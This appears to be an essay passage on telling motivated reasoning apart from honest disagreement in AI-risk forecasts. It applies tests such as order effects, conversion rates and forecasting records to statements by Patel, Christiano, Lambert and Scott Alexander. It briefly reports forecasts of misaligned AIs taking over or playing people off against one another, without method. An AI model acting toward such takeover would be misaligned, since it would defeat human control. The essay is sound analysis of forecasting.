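Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a listener hears a p(doom) of 90% from one person and 2% from another, distrusts both, and settles on 46%. She has let two people she distrusts set her estimate, and either could have moved it by giving a more extreme number. If their testimony is worthless, she should return to the estimate her other evidence supports, which could be 5% or 80%.

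### Dates, readers and converts

Little showed that beliefs alone cannot distinguish a motivated reasoner from an unbiased one with different priors, so a useful test must use information beyond the reasoner's beliefs.

Dates are often the easiest thing to check. In the Mechanize dispute, for example, Barnett's old comments counted against the idea that he had adopted his views to suit his company. Paul Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board when he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AIs taking over within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. His board seat therefore can't explain most of what he believes.

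Showing that a belief came before a commitment does not rule out an older motive, and the order is also hard to establish. Oliver may insist that he honestly judged the opera best before he committed to it. Lewis suspects that many people who say this are mistaken, though it is hard to prove which ones.

Another of Lewis's tests compares people who met the same arguments in different orders. A researcher could have 400 students read a pessimistic essay and an optimistic one, in an order chosen at random for each student. If those who read the pessimistic essay first ended with an average p(doom) of 25%, and the others with 15%, the order must have influenced them, because they all had the same information. The experiment would not show which average was closer to the truth. Outside an experiment, the comparison is weaker still, because people who look for pessimistic books first may already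 differ from those who don't.

Lewis also suggests watching which way well-informed people change their minds. If they tend to switch from supporting the opera to supporting malaria prevention, that is some evidence against the opera. In his own movement, more people seemed to move from global poverty to the far future than the other way, and they seemed better informed. But he realised that this could happen even if the case for the far future was weak, because poverty is a much better-known cause. Most people meet it first, and only those who read widely ever hear the arguments for the far future.

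The same problem affects AI, because most people start out unworried. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 informed people are unworried and 500 are worried. If 4% of the unworried become worried and 20% of the worried stop worrying, there are 380 converts to worry and only 100 in the other direction, even though a worried person is five times as likely to change their mind. Anyone who uses this test should compare the rates of conversion rather than the number of converts.

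Converts may also all be responding to the same thing. Many people shortened their timelines in November 2026 after METR's investigation of Anthropic, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the investigation itself. People also don't move in the same direction on every question. According to the title of a podcast episode, *Alignment with Awakening*, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad has lowered his p(doom) to 5%.

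### What a forecasting record can show

People who work at an opera house may favour it because they know more about it than outsiders do. To distinguish this from bias, Lewis suggests checking whether insiders correctly predict how expert opinion will change.

Employees of AI companies do quite well on this test when the question is how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz was impatient with people who needed METR to persuade them of the pace, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their research was speeding up. He thought many of these people were correcting an earlier failure to update. The employees seem to have known something about the pace of progress that outsiders were slow to believe, though Lambert may be right that the companies' culture amplifies anxiety.

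This success does not automatically make predictions about the risk of extinction reliable, and Lambert objected to inferring that it does. Someone who correctly predicts how quickly AI will learn to write software has not shown that they can predict what goals a superintelligent AI will have.

Lambert argues against pessimists by pointing out that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. How much this matters depends on the probabilities people gave, so a critic who remembers only that pessimists were "loud" cannot work it out. If one person put the chance of some disaster by 2026 at 10% and another put it at 1%, its absence multiplies the odds in favour of the second person's judgement by only 1.1. If they gave the same figures for ten independent disasters and none happened, the odds multiply by about 2.6, which is enough to take seriously.

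Nobody can keep a fair record of predictions of human extinction. Each year that humanity survives counts slightly against the pessimists, but if they turn out to be right, nobody will be left to record it. Forecasts of smaller events can count for or against either side.

### Whether a change of mind spreads

Lewis suggests that one warning sign for people checking their own beliefs is a change of mind that stops too soon. If Eleanor becomes convinced that the far future matters most, this should affect where she gives money and perhaps what job she does. If her actions stay the same and only her reasons for them change, she should be suspicious.

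The details of a recommendation can also give grounds for suspicion. A donor who now supports animal charities for the sake of the far future should presumably prefer those that do most to change people's attitudes to other species. But Lewis observes that people who make this argument usually recommend the same animal charities as before.

Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind in November 2026 is a good case to test. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel says that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AIs to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

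He was struck by how quickly AI had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He had expected AI's weaknesses to matter more, but he decided that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best, because researchers can quickly measure whether an idea works. He also cites Anthropic's figures showing that its Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

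Patel's answer to "How suddenly?" changed along with his answer to "How soon?", since he expects automated research to compress a lot of progress into a single year. The link is reasonable, because the speed-up is part of his argument for the earlier date. But when he answered critics later that month, he still maintained, as he had for a year and a half, that the models' weak ability to learn makes them less useful at work. If only his mood had changed, he would probably have dropped this view too.

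Patel could honestly move his date several years earlier without becoming much more pessimistic overall, but the danger should seem much more urgent to him. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives by 2030 and a 10% chance if it arrives later. If their probability that it arrives by 2030 rises from 10% to 60%, their p(doom) rises only from 11% to 16%, but the part of it that comes from AI arriving by 2030 rises from 2% to 12%.

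Patel's later interviews fit this. Three days after publishing the essay, he released an interview in which Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three without a slowdown, and argued for pausing now instead of later. On 27 November, Patel introduced Kokotajlo and Erdil by calling timelines a big crux in their disagreement about whether AI would soon kill everyone. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that he did not expect everyone to be dead within a couple of years, but did expect people to lose control to misaligned AIs unless the companies slowed down substantially. Patel therefore sees that beliefs about timelines affect beliefs about risk, so his own change of mind about timelines should affect his view of the risk.

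His concern was not new, however. CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment* quotes an earlier conversation in which he worried that AIs would play people off against one another, as the East India Company did with the provinces of India. In September, in *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) asked an OpenAI researcher how anyone would know that alignment was solved before AI began to improve itself. That interview is a poor baseline because Patel says his timelines changed during the three months before his essay, which include September. The earlier conversation is a better baseline and suggests that he already worried about a takeover when he thought one was further away.

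An interviewer's questions show what he thinks is important, but not how probable he thinks it is. Measuring how far the change spread would require his p(doom) from the spring and from December.

### Checking one's own list

Lewis admits that he once made suspicious arguments for fighting poverty, and doubts that he decided to stay in medicine on the merits. The blogger Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) makes this kind of self-examination unusually easy because it gives probabilities for most of the disputed questions, usually with arguments in both directions.

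Several of his estimates refer to a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The table fits his answers to the six questions.

| Question | Alexander's answer | Direction and confidence | Linked to his answers on |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon? | 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Somewhat pessimistic, with low confidence | Suddenness, alignment, coordination |
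| How suddenly? | Even odds that AI surpasses the top geniuses in most fields within four years after that, and a 25% chance that it takes less than one | In between | Timing, warnings |
| How hard to make it do what is intended? | 20% chance, with present efforts, that the first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | Optimistic, with moderate confidence | Timing, coordination |
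| Do warnings come in time? | 50% chance of a disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as 9/11 did | Evenly balanced | Suddenness, coordination |
| Do governments and companies coordinate? | 40% chance that the US and China agree on a well-designed pause in time | Slightly pessimistic | Timing, alignment, warnings |
| How bad is a failure? | Nobody could stop an AI that wanted humanity gone, though even a dictator who used AI to seize power would probably not be brutal | Pessimistic about misaligned AI, optimistic about coups | None |

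These six answers mix pessimism and optimism, and most are not very confident. Some of the agreement among them has an obvious common cause. Alexander's main reason for expecting either an early date or a sudden leap is that AI might speed up its own improvement, which he calls one of the biggest blank spots in his model. He also says longer timelines and more warnings would make both a pause and successful alignment more likely.

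Alexander's overall estimate deserves more suspicion. He had a p(doom) of 20% before he thought a pause was realistic. He now gives a pause a 40% chance, and notes that this might seem to require lowering his p(doom) to 12%. He keeps it at 20%, and admits that this might be "a failure of emotional propagation" or attachment to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

He has a better defence than this admission suggests. The figure of 12% assumes that a pause would remove the risk completely, but he thinks a pause would mostly delay it. He also thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer. He says his real estimate is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% when he allows for the possibility of one, and that he rounds both to 20%. If the unrounded figures were 23% and 18%, the risk in worlds with a pause would be about 10%, less than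 half the risk in worlds without one. That is a believable effect for a pause, so the rounding hides a change of only a few points.

A larger problem is that the 20% covers only the chance that the first AIs past the point of no return eliminate humanity. If they don't, Alexander sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Together these come to 44% (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%), so a reader who saw only his p(doom) would think him much more hopeful about the future than he is.

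Another possible bias is towards the middle, which a count of pessimistic and optimistic answers would not reveal. Alexander says he is more optimistic about alignment than most people who think about AI safety, probably because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws. He gives about equal weight to most of the specialists on one side and to most other AI experts and common sense on the other. On timelines, he prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly for what he calls "cowardly" reasons. Someone who wants to sound moderate can reach a mixed set of answers this way and still be as biased as a person whose answers all agree. He has invited readers to submit their own numbers, and promises to think hard wherever all the smart people disagree with him. This could expose an eccentric mistake, but it would do little to correct a habit of staying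 close to other people's opinions.

A better check would be for Alexander to write down in advance how he would respond to particular news. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines, so a revision as large as the one that group made in November 2026 should move his own dates earlier. By his own reasoning, earlier dates should also make a pause and successful alignment less likely. If he changed his dates and still gave a p(doom) of 20%, rounding would no longer be a good explanation for the unchanged number.
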